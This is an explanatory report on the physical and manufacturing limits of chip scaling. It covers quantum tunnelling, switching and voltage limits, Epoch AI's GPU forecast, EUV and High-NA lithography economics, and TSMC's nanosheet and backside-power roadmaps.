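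Imec expects areas to shrink 3.2-fold from the 2 nm process to the 0.3 nm process, whereas they would shrink 44-fold if the names were lengths. The gate pitch accounts for a factor of only 1.2. Most of the rest comes from shorter cells, partly because designers will stack one transistor on top of another. Real products do not match the roadmap exactly. TSMC's "3 nm" process already has a gate pitch of 45 nm, and Intel's newer 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nm.

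### Tunnelling through thin barriers

An electron's quantum wave reaches a short way into any barrier, so an electron sometimes appears on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The chance of this falls exponentially with the thickness d of the barrier:

P ≈ e^(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

Here φ is the height of the barrier above the electron's energy, m is the electron's effective mass in the material, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator under the gate, φ is about 3.1 electronvolts and m is about 0.4 of a free electron's mass, so 2κ is about 11 per nanometre. Thinning the layer by 0.2 nm, less than the width of an atom, lets through about ten times as many electrons.

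A thinner insulator gives the gate better control of the channel. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists an estimate from 2000 that the practical minimum thickness for silicon dioxide is 1.3 nm, with at least 0.7 nm needed for an ideal barrier and at least 0.6 nm more for the roughness of its two surfaces. That limit held for silicon dioxide, but transistors kept shrinking because chipmakers switched to hafnium oxide. It stores about five times as much charge at the same thickness and voltage, so a layer five times as thick gives the gate the same control and blocks far more of the tunnelling.

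When a silicon transistor is off, its channel is a barrier, but electrons can tunnel through it from source to drain. If the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts high and the effective mass is 0.2 times the free electron mass, the probability of tunnelling is about e^(−2.9L), where L is the channel length in nanometres. At room temperature, the fraction of electrons with enough energy to go over the barrier is about e^(−15.5). The two are equal when the channel is a little over 5 nm long, and tunnelling dominates in shorter channels. This crude estimate assumes a barrier with square edges, but it fits the published limits of about 3 nm that Epoch AI collected for gate length. Silicon gates are about 12 nm long, so something else stops them from shrinking before tunnelling does.

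### How sharply a transistor can turn off

Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and the number with enough energy to cross a barrier falls by a factor of e for every kT of extra height. The gate can raise the barrier by at most one millivolt for each millivolt applied to it. To cut the current tenfold, the gate voltage therefore has to change by at least

S = (kT/q) ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at 300 kelvin

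where q is the charge of an electron. Engineers call S the subthreshold swing. At 85 °C, a more typical temperature for a busy chip, the minimum is 71 millivolts. Real transistors do worse because the silicon around the channel absorbs some of the gate's influence.

A transistor with a threshold of 300 millivolts can reduce its current by at most a factor of 100,000 between threshold and zero gate voltage, and by less when it is hot. This limit does not depend on the transistor's dimensions, so shrinking transistors by Dennard's scaling rules did not make the current fall more steeply with gate voltage.

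Some experimental transistors avoid the limit by letting only electrons within a narrow range of energies tunnel into the channel, which excludes the high-energy electrons that leak over an ordinary barrier. *More Moore* (2020), a chapter of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), describes these steep-switching devices as the only remaining way to reduce power after 2026. It also notes that most cannot match CMOS performance at normal supply voltages, and gives them supporting roles alongside CMOS.

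### Gate control over a short channel

Both the gate and the drain affect the barrier in the channel. When the transistor is off, the drain is often at the full supply voltage, and its electric field reaches into the channel and lowers the barrier. This hardly matters in a long channel, but in a short one the drain partly turns the transistor on by itself.

Engineers measure drain-induced barrier lowering as the threshold voltage lost per volt on the drain, and IRDS considers less than 100 millivolts per volt good control. With a 0.7-volt supply, a transistor at that limit loses 70 millivolts of threshold voltage. Even with an ideal swing of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, that loss multiplies its leakage by about 15.

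A length λ describes how far the drain's influence reaches. For a thin channel with a gate above and below it,

λ = √( (ε_s / 2ε_ox) × t_s × t_ox )

where t_s is the thickness of the silicon, t_ox is the thickness of the insulator (expressed as the equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide), and the ratio of the two materials' dielectric constants, ε_s/ε_ox, is 3. With silicon 5 nm thick and an insulator equivalent to 1 nm, λ is 2.7 nm. A common rule of thumb asks for a gate at least five times as long as λ, which gives about 14 nm. IBM's 12 nm gate is already slightly shorter than that.

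Shorter gates therefore need thinner silicon, but the 5 nm sheets in IBM's latest chip are already only about 15 rows of atoms thick, according to Engadget's *IBM says it has created the world's first sub-1 nanometer chip*. In much thinner sheets, electrons scatter off both surfaces so often that the current drops. IRDS expects channel length to settle at around 12 nm because the gate can't adequately control shorter channels. That is only 25 percent shorter than "3 nm" nanosheet processes can achieve, according to Communications of the ACM.

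Wrapping the gate around the channel has kept leakage manageable so far. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors leaking 10 nanoamperes each at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget. For fin-shaped transistors, whose gate covers three sides of the channel, they use a measured leakage 50,000 times lower, which reduces the total to about 0.01 watts. Real accelerators leak more than this because their fast circuits have lower threshold voltages.

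### The floor on supply voltage

The finite steepness of switching also sets a minimum supply voltage. Noise slightly shifts the voltages that reach each logic gate, so the gate has to output voltages closer to the correct values. Otherwise errors would grow from gate to gate until 0 and 1 became indistinguishable. Around the switching point, the output must therefore change by more than the input, so the gain must be greater than 1.

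Consider an inverter with a supply voltage V so low that both its transistors stay below threshold, and write v for kT/q, which is 25.9 millivolts at 300 kelvin. With an ideal swing, the n-type transistor's current is proportional to

e^(V_in/v) × (1 − e^(−V_out/v))

The first factor is the exponential effect of the gate. The second is there because no net current flows when source and drain are at the same voltage. The p-type transistor follows the mirror image of this formula, with V − V_in in place of V_in and V − V_out in place of V_out. The output settles where the two currents are equal. Differentiating that condition at the midpoint, where input and output are both V/2, gives a gain of e^(V/2v) − 1. This exceeds 1 only when e^(V/2v) is greater than 2, so

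V > 2 ln 2 × kT/q ≈ 36 millivolts

Swanson and Meindl derived this bound, and Ho and colleagues consider it theoretically sound. For a transistor with a worse swing S, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 1 + S/(v ln 10). At 85 °C and a swing of 100 millivolts per decade, the minimum supply voltage is about 54 millivolts.

Today's processors run at about 0.7 volts. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so reaching 36 millivolts would cut that energy nearly 400-fold, but nobody expects to get close. At 36 millivolts, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off. Ho and colleagues think the error correction needed to compute with such a small difference would cancel the energy savings.

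Leakage sets a higher practical minimum voltage. Below threshold, a circuit slows exponentially as its voltage falls, so idle transistors leak for longer during each operation. At some point the extra leakage outweighs the saving in switching energy. Zhai and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues, found this point at around 0.2 volts for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. Markov also gives about 0.2 volts as the limit and notes that simple circuits have reached it.

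Such circuits are slow, and commercial chips have to be fast. Another estimate that Ho and colleagues cite adds 0.3 volts to deliver enough current, for a total of 0.5 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, which is probably a realistic estimate of what fast chips of the present kind can still gain from lower voltage. In the 2022 roadmap, the voltage falls only to 0.6 volts.

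### Counting atoms and photons

Differences between individual transistors are another reason to keep the voltage up. In older transistors, dopant atoms set the threshold voltage, and they land at random in the channel. The number of dopants in a region that should contain N varies by about √N, so a count of 5,000 varies by 1.4 percent. A region 30 nm long, 30 nm wide and 10 nm deep, with 5 × 10¹⁸ dopants per cubic centimetre, holds only about 45, so the count varies by 15 percent.

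Chipmakers responded by leaving the channel nearly undoped and setting the threshold voltage through the choice of gate metal. IRDS lists both as ways to reduce variation, but other sources of variation remain, such as rough edges. In a sheet 15 atoms thick, one missing layer changes the thickness by 7 percent.

Small variations between transistors become serious when a chip has billions of them. If threshold voltages varied around their average with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts, about 23,000 of the H100's 80 billion transistors would have a threshold more than 100 millivolts too high, and about 80 would have one more than 120 millivolts too high. Near a supply of 0.2 volts, where current depends exponentially on voltage, an extra 100 millivolts makes a transistor almost 50 times slower, and the whole chip's clock would have to slow down to accommodate it. At 0.7 volts, the same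 transistor is only somewhat slow.

The light that prints the patterns also arrives as individual photons. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose photons each carry 14 times as much energy as those of the 193 nm light used before, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many. A typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 20 photons per square nanometre. If the light-sensitive coating absorbs a fifth of them, a spot 5 nm on a side absorbs about 100, give or take 10. This random variation makes some edges ragged however good the optics are. A higher dose reduces the raggedness but slows the machine down.

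### Thin wires and small contacts

A chip's wires become more resistive as they shrink. Halving a wire's width and height quarters its cross-section, so its resistance per millimetre rises fourfold. Copper wires also need a lining to stop copper atoms from spreading into the surrounding insulator, and the lining does not shrink in proportion. If the lining is 2 nm thick on the sides and bottom, a wire 20 nm wide and 40 nm tall has 608 square nanometres of copper in its cross-section. A wire half that size in each direction has only 108, so its resistance per millimetre is 5.6 times as high. Resistance rises further because an electron in bulk copper travels about 40 nm between collisions, so in a strip 6 nm wide it often hits the walls.

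IRDS says wire resistance has begun to grow exponentially. Beyond the 10 nm node, the largest part of a circuit's delay is usually wire resistance multiplied by the capacitance at the far end of the wire, so a stronger transistor does little to speed the circuit up. With these effects included, IRDS expected circuits with realistic wiring to slow by an average of about 1 percent per node between 2020 and 2034. It also projected that wires, which current gradually wears away, would last half as long with each generation. eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* reports that imec expects the distance between wires to stop shrinking at 16 to 12 nm in about 2030. That distance is already below 18 nm in IBM's latest laboratory chip, according to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?*.

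Contacts are also hard to shrink, because current enters the transistor through the small area where metal meets silicon, and a smaller area means more resistance. IRDS estimated that resistance in series with the channel already reduced a transistor's current by 40 percent or more in 2020, so it reserves about 14 nm of each gate pitch for the contact. The contact, the 12 nm gate and two 6 nm spacers add up to 38 nm, the gate pitch at which IRDS expects shrinking to stop.

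Forecasts of when this will happen have slipped. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that the roadmap's engineers expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024, with channels of around 12 nm. The 2020 edition forecast saturation around 2028, and imec now projects that the gate pitch will reach 42 nm in about 2030 and stay there for several years. The forecast lengths have changed much less than the dates, which is some reason to trust the lengths.

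### Epoch AI's forecast for GPUs

Some forecasters have tried to turn the limits on size into a limit on the performance of a whole chip. Epoch AI did so in 2022 with data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It began with 21 features of each chip and found that two of them, the number of processor cores and the "process size" (the node name in nanometres), explained 95 percent of the variation in performance. The fitted formula, with performance measured in FP32 operations per second, is

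log₁₀(performance) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores raises performance by a factor of about 1.9, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by a factor of only about 1.3. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.

Epoch AI extended the trends in process size and core count into the future and stopped each at a limit. It set a hard minimum of 0.7 nm for process size, the channel thickness of a laboratory transistor from 2020, and estimated that the true limit probably lies between 0.7 and 3 nm. Once shrinking ends, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. This also has a rough limit, since no GPU in the data had used fewer than about 600,000 transistors per core. Predicted performance stays flat after both limits are reached.

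Across a thousand simulations, the median date was 2030 for the end of transistor shrinking and 2033 for the end of all performance growth. Simulated performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second.

The formula works reasonably well on a chip that was not used to fit it. For the H100, which has 16,896 cores and a "4 nm" label, it predicts 5.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the real figure is 6.7 × 10¹³. AMD's MI300X, from 2023, reaches about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, already within the forecast range for the ceiling.

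FP32 performance has hardly risen in later chips. AMD's MI355X, from 2025, also performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and NVIDIA's B200 stays below 10¹⁴ with 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100. Physics did not cause this apparent early plateau. Both companies have been using their extra transistors for matrix units that handle FP16 and smaller formats, which Epoch AI's FP32 measure leaves out. In FP16, the H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the top of the forecast range. Flat FP32 performance in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that the forecast was right.

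The deeper problem is that Epoch AI's model limits process size, which is the label for a generation of chips. The model treats 0.7 nm as an absolute minimum, and IBM announced a working "0.7 nm" chip in June 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* first describes the chip's nodes as 0.7 nm "wide" and compares them with a red blood cell 10,000 times larger, but later explains that 7 angstroms (0.7 nm) refers to the generation of chips.

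The chip's actual dimensions are much larger. Its silicon sheets are about 5 nm thick, the same as in IBM's "2 nm" transistor. IBM doubled the density by stacking transistors, and says nearly 100 billion of them fit on a chip the size of a fingernail. If that chip is 150 square millimetres, each transistor takes up about 1,500 square nanometres, a square 39 nm on a side.

Epoch AI called process size a "made-up term" but defended using it by showing that process names had closely followed the transistor's smallest real dimension, either the gate length or the fin width. That was a fair reason to use the names to fit past data, but it does not justify using them to set a physical minimum, because the names can keep getting smaller after the dimension stops shrinking. In imec's roadmap, the names fall to 0.3 nm while the gate pitch stays near 40 nm.

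The 0.7 nm figure is far too small as a physical length, because silicon gates stop shrinking at about 12 nm. But it is too large as a label, because lower cells and stacked transistors can keep raising density, and Epoch AI stated that it had not modelled 3D designs. These errors act in opposite directions, and the median date of 2030 for the end of shrinking agrees well with imec's date for the gate pitch, though partly by luck. The later ceiling on performance is much less certain because it also depends on a minimum number of transistors per core, which is based on past designs rather than a physical law.

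Epoch AI also left out heat, except where the published size limits already included it. This makes its forecast too optimistic. IRDS projected that a processor could reach 2.9 gigahertz in 2034 if nothing limited its power, but only 0.8 gigahertz if its power per unit of area had to stay constant. With constant power per unit of area, total throughput would grow 3.8-fold over six generations instead of 14-fold.

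## How ever finer patterns are printed

A 12 nm gate is useful only if a factory can print billions of them in the right places. Factories do this by lithography, which works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. The slide is the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The factory coats a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive film called resist, and a machine called a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it. The scanner then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy, as described in *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes every commercial EUV scanner. A developing liquid washes away either the lit or the unlit resist, depending on the type of resist, and an etching step cuts the pattern into the areas the resist no longer covers. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, each of which must line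 up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

### The resolution rule

The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure is

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the lighting. Its physical lower limit is 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*.

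That limit comes from diffraction. A mask of parallel lines repeating at a pitch p splits the light into beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The optics have to collect at least two of these beams, because only their interference produces bright and dark stripes on the wafer. The optics accept sines from −NA to +NA, a range of 2NA. If the light arrives at a tilt, one beam can enter at one edge of that range and its neighbour at the other, so the finest printable pitch is λ/(2NA). A single line takes up half the pitch, or 0.25 λ/NA.

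Wavelength gave the largest single improvement. Scanners that use 193 nm light reach a numerical aperture of 1.35 with water between the lens and the wafer, which gives about 43 nm at a k₁ of 0.3. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the rest of the progress since has come from wider optics:

| Scanner | NA | Smallest feature, k₁ = 0.3 | Smallest feature, k₁ = 0.25 | Depth of focus (standard EUV = 1) |
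|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 0.33 | 12.3 nm | 10.2 nm | 1 |
| High-NA EUV | 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm | 0.36 |
| Hyper-NA EUV (proposed) | 0.75 | 5.4 nm | 4.5 nm | 0.19 |

The usual published resolution figures are 13 nm for standard EUV and 8 nm for High-NA, as in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. Both correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. Lines 13 nm wide with 13 nm gaps repeat every 26 nm, so standard EUV can already print the gate pitch of today's chips, about 48 nm, in one exposure. High-NA mainly helps with the wires, whose pitch is close to 20 nm.

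For this reason the most quoted benefit of High-NA is misleading. Evertiq's *SK hynix introduces ‘industry’s first’ commercial High NA EUV* (2025) reports that the machine prints transistors 1.7 times smaller and makes them 2.9 times denser. The density figure is the square of the first number, so it would hold if every dimension of a chip shrank with the optics, but contacts, spacers and gate control keep the gate pitch near 40 nm however finely a scanner prints.

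### Light from tin droplets

No lamp or ordinary laser produces strong light at 13.5 nm. In an EUV source, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin into a chamber each second. The droplets are about 20 micrometres wide and travel at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse then vaporises it into a plasma. The plasma reaches about 500,000 kelvin, according to ASML, and emits EUV light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that the heat strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom. A curved mirror collects the light, while a stream of gas carries off tin debris that would otherwise coat the mirror.

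Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air. The scanner therefore works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on it. An EUV mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light at best, so less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections. This loss is why the brightness of the source limits how quickly a scanner can work.

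### One exposure instead of several

Standard EUV can print wires at a 20 nm pitch only if the chipmaker splits the pattern between several masks, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart for the optics to resolve. Every added mask brings another exposure, more etching and another chance of misalignment or defects.

For the most critical wiring layers of the A14 and A10 nodes, standard EUV would need three or four masks and High-NA needs one, according to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*. Imec runs a High-NA laboratory jointly with ASML, so it has an interest in the technology. In 2024 it reported printing lines at a 16 nm pitch in resist. Turning resist patterns into working wires is harder. In 2025 imec reported metal lines at a 20 nm pitch, which it describes as yielding, and ruthenium lines at 18 nm. It expects the practical limit for mass production to stay above 16 nm.

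Wider optics also sharpen features that standard EUV can already print. For holes and pillars at a 29 nm pitch, imec found that sizes varied 18 to 42 percent less with High-NA, and the exposure needed about 60 percent less light. High-NA can also print wires that turn corners. Since the mid-to-late 2000s, the wires in each critical layer have had to run in a single direction, so a turn has required an extra layer. Imec estimates that curved shapes can reduce the area of some standard cells by 20 percent.

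### What High-NA costs in return

High-NA scanners print only half as much area per exposure as standard EUV scanners because the mask reflects light. Light strikes the mask at about 6 degrees from the vertical and leaves at about 6 degrees on the other side, so the incoming and outgoing cones of light must be narrow enough not to overlap. Optics that shrink the pattern fourfold have a quarter of their numerical aperture on the mask side. The resulting cone extends 4.7 degrees to each side in standard EUV, which is narrow enough, but 7.9 degrees at a numerical aperture of 0.55, which is too wide. The mask's absorbing pattern also casts shadows when light strikes it at larger angles from the vertical.

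The design paper *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* (2017) concluded that the optics had to shrink the pattern eightfold. Doing this in both directions with a mask of the same size would have reduced the printed field to a quarter, so the designers chose eightfold reduction in one direction and fourfold in the other. This halves the field, from 26 by 33 millimetres (858 mm²) to 26 by 16.5 (429 mm²). To print a chip as large as NVIDIA's H100 (814 mm²) with High-NA, a manufacturer must either expose it in two halves whose wires meet precisely at the seam or divide the design into smaller chips.

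Depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, is proportional to λ/NA², so High-NA has only 36 percent of the depth of focus of standard EUV. The resist has to be thinner to stay within that range, so it absorbs fewer photons and gives less protection during etching. ASML expects better levelling and a new wafer clamp to give a focus tolerance of at least 30 nm.

High-NA machines cost about $400 million each, twice the price of a standard EUV machine, according to Cherney's *Intel turns to next-generation ASML tool to help make its laptop chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV systems, an average of $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), so the gap may have narrowed.

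Price alone understates the extra cost of High-NA machines, since they are also slower. ASML rates its current model at 135 wafers an hour, compared with about 220 for its standard NXE:3800E. At $400 million against $270 million, a High-NA exposure therefore has about 2.4 times the machine cost of a standard one. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports a similar estimate of 2.5 times from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that ratio, one High-NA exposure costs more than two standard exposures but less than three. SemiAnalysis expected High-NA to become the cheaper choice for most layers around 2030.

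### Where High-NA stands in late 2026

Intel is the only company that sells chips made with High-NA. ASML announced in July 2026, in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, that Intel was using it on selected layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, made on Intel's 18A process, with yields equal to standard EUV. Intel has qualified those layers on both High-NA and standard machines. The two kinds of machine seem to print the same circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, so buyers of these laptops probably gain nothing from High-NA yet.

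Intel also announced in September that it had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines. According to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, the total includes wafers used for machine certification and research as well as production, and neither company has disclosed how many were product wafers. Intel accounts for about 74 percent of the 1.35 million wafers exposed on High-NA machines worldwide.

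Ten High-NA machines are running at four customers, and ASML is shipping or installing three more, according to udn's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026). The machines are available 84 percent of the time, against a target of 93 percent. They reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, and ASML aims for 180 by the end of the decade. This is well behind the original plan. When Intel ordered the first production model, ASML (2022) promised more than 200 wafers an hour and use in manufacturing in 2025.

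The other large chipmakers have now set dates:

| Company | Planned use in volume production |
|---|---|
| Intel | Selected layers since 2026 |
| Samsung | Memory, by 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Memory, by 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic, from 2030 |
| Micron | Machines ordered, no date |

Memory makers can move sooner partly because their chips are small enough for several to fit in half a field. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave chip size as the reason in The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

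### Why TSMC waited and Intel did not

TSMC owns High-NA machines but uses them only for research. Patria.cz's *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé, tvrdí TSMC* reports that TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said in April 2026 that they were too expensive and that existing EUV machines still allowed substantial progress. IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its A14 process to deliver up to 15 percent more performance or 30 percent lower energy use without High-NA. Its A12 and A13 processes, due in 2029, will also use standard EUV, but A13 raises density by only 6 percent over A14, which suggests that standard machines have little room for further improvement. High-NA's half-size field is a particular problem for TSMC because the company makes the largest AI accelerators.

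ASML's main argument for moving early is that High-NA removes costly steps, which the company's own data show, according to Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026). Intel's argument is based more on experience. Cutress notes that Intel adopted standard EUV late and was delayed for years as a result. Intel designed 18A to work without High-NA, so a failed High-NA layer does little harm, and its engineers can learn the machine before the 14A process needs it.

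The cost estimates support TSMC's strategy for any layer that needs only one or two standard exposures, and TSMC's 2030 date matches SemiAnalysis's crossover. Intel is paying extra now for experience, which will be worth the money only if 14A attracts enough customers.

### After High-NA

Photons still arrive at random with finer optics. At the typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a square 13 nm on a side receives about 3,400 photons and one 8 nm on a side about 1,300. Giving the smaller square as many photons requires a dose 2.6 times as high, about 80 millijoules, which slows the scanner. In its slides at EUV Litho (2017), ASML assumed a dose of 60 millijoules and a 500-watt source for 150 wafers an hour. High-NA's better contrast reduces the dose for features of today's size, but shrinking the features cancels that reduction.

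Brighter light sources would help. ASML has raised the power of a test source from 600 to 1,000 watts by doubling the number of droplets to 100,000 per second and hitting each with three laser pulses, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML calls this a research milestone and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour on standard machines by 2030.

Larger masks would restore the full field. The pattern for a 33-millimetre field, enlarged eightfold, is 264 millimetres long, so it fits on a 12-inch mask but not on today's 6-inch (152-millimetre) one. ASML (2026) and TSMC plan a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Braun reports in *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* that larger masks would allow chips of about 800 mm² without stitching and raise productivity by about 40 percent. But the industry would have to replace the equipment that makes, inspects and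 handles masks.

Hyper-NA, with a numerical aperture of at least 0.75, would be the next step in optics. ASML's researchers think chipmakers will need it in the second half of the 2030s, according to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, but the company has not committed to building it. Hyper-NA's resolution would be fine enough for the 12 nm wire pitch at which imec expects shrinking to end, but its depth of focus would be only about half that of High-NA.

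Others want to replace the light source. The American start-up xLight plans a free-electron laser, in which a particle accelerator sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through rows of magnets that make them swerve and emit light. One laser could supply up to 20 scanners, according to 陳 in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*. xLight has not yet demonstrated a working source for a scanner. The U.S. Department of Commerce has awarded it $150 million to build a prototype, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, and the company aims to produce its first wafers by 2028. The installation would measure about 100 by 50 metres, according to Jacobs in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*.

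xLight also hopes to reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. Today's mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so this would require new optics. It would also worsen the photon noise, since the same dose of 2 nm light contains only about a seventh as many photons.

Substrate, another American start-up, wants to print with X-rays from a compact accelerator inside the scanner, and to run its own factories instead of selling machines. The company says it has printed 12 nm features that vary by about 0.25 nm across a wafer (Howells, 2026, *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*). By the resolution rule, 12 nm is about what a standard EUV scanner achieves in one exposure, and a feature's width is not a measure of how closely features can be packed. Howells thinks going from a laboratory demonstration to reliable mass production could take a decade or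 more, as it did for EUV.

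## New transistor structures and what they have delivered

A gate loses control of its channel below about 12 nm, so finer printing helps little beyond that point. Chipmakers have therefore made most of their recent progress by changing the transistor's shape and the way it receives power. Researchers are also testing new channel materials and transistors stacked on top of each other.

| Structure | Obstacle it removes | Status in late 2026 |
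|---|---|---|
| Fin | Current leaks beneath a flat gate | In production since about 2012 |
| Nanosheet | The base of a fin has no gate, and fins come in whole numbers | In production at Samsung, Intel and TSMC |
| Backside power | Thin wires waste power and take up space | In production at Intel, due at TSMC in 2027 |
| Stacked transistors | n-type and p-type transistors need a gap between them | Laboratory, with forecasts of production in 2031 to 2033 |
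| Channels a few atoms thick | Silicon sheets cannot get much thinner than 5 nm | Laboratory, no production date |

### Fins and nanosheets

A flat transistor's gate controls the channel from only one side, so short channels leak current through silicon too far from the gate for it to control. A fin is a thin upright wall of silicon with the gate on both sides and the top, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. Fins have been common since 2012, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026).

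A fin also carries more current than a flat transistor that occupies the same area. A fin 50 nm tall and 7 nm wide has 107 nm of surface under the gate, as much as a flat transistor 107 nm wide. Chipmakers made fins taller with each generation so that each transistor needed fewer of them. But tall fins are fragile, and the gate does not surround the base, where the fin joins the wafer. Transistors also need a whole number of fins, so a designer who wants slightly less current than two fins provide must drop to one, which halves the current.

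Nanosheet transistors solve both problems. The factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into strips and dissolves the silicon-germanium. This leaves a stack of separate silicon sheets, and the gate fills the space around them. Three sheets 40 nm wide and 5 nm thick, the size IBM used in 2021, have 270 nm of surface under the gate in a strip 40 nm wide. Designers can choose the width of the sheets, so they can set the current more precisely than with fins. TSMC stacks three sheets and Intel four.

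Better control lowers the subthreshold swing, the increase in gate voltage that raises the current tenfold. More Than Moore gives typical values of 80 to 100 millivolts for flat transistors, 65 to 85 for fin transistors and 60 to 75 for transistors with gates on all sides. If a new structure lowers the swing from 90 to 70 millivolts, a threshold of 233 millivolts blocks leakage as well as 300 did before. The supply voltage can then also fall by 67 millivolts, which saves about 18 percent of the switching energy when starting from 0.7 volts.

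Samsung sold the first nanosheet chips in 2022, for mining cryptocurrency. TSMC started volume production of its first nanosheet process, N2, in the fourth quarter of 2025. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company would more than double the capacity of its 2 nm family in 2027, according to UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*.

### Power from the back of the wafer

On most chips, all the wires lie above the transistors. Power enters at the top and passes down through layers of ever thinner wires, which take up space that signal wires could use. An accelerator that draws 700 watts at 0.7 volts takes in 1,000 amperes. If its power wiring has a resistance of only 50 microohms, the wiring loses 50 watts as heat.

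Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wires beneath its transistors. The factory bonds the finished wafer face down to a supporting wafer and grinds away the silicon from behind until it almost reaches the transistors. It then builds thick, low-resistance power wires on the exposed side, leaving the front for signal wires. Intel already uses this method in its 18A process.

A16 is TSMC's first process with backside power and is otherwise a version of N2P, its improved 2 nm process. Compared with N2P, it offers 8 to 10 percent more speed or 15 to 20 percent less power, and 7 to 10 percent more density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC has moved A16 from 2026 to 2027 on its roadmap. Kevin Zhang of TSMC said the process would be ready in 2026 and that the new date reflects when customers will need volume production.

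Wafer bonding and grinding add cost, so backside power suits some products better than others. Wei told investors that some AI accelerators may use it but iPhones do not. TSMC therefore plans a new process every year for phones and laptops, and one with backside power every two years for data centres. But AI customers have also shown strong interest in A14, a 2028 process without backside power.

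### What TSMC's new processes gain

A designer can take the full speed gain in the table below at the same power, the full power reduction at the same speed, or part of each.

| Step | Speed | Power | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm to N2 | +15% | −30% | over +15% (whole chip) | Late 2025 |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | +20% (logic) | 2026 |
| N2P to A16 | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | +7 to 10% (whole chip) | 2027 |
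| N2P to A14 | +14% | −23% | +25% | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | small gain | about −5% | +6% | 2029 |

TSMC's two sets of figures for A14 have different baselines. TSMC (2025) promised up to 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power than plain N2, along with over 20 percent more logic density. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, a report on a TSMC workshop in Munich, gives newer figures of 14, 23 and 25 percent, which compare A14 with N2P, a process that is harder to beat.

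The two power figures for A14 agree almost exactly. N2 uses 70 percent of the power of the 3 nm process before it, according to TSMC's *Logic*, and N2P uses 64 percent, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. So N2P uses about 91 percent of N2's power. If A14 uses 70 percent of N2's power, it uses 77 percent of N2P's (70/91), a saving of 23 percent. The speed figures don't match as well. N2P is 3 to 5 percent faster than N2, so a process 14 percent faster than N2P would be 17 to 20 percent faster than N2, more than TSMC promised in 2025. Either A14 has become faster in development or TSMC measured different circuits.

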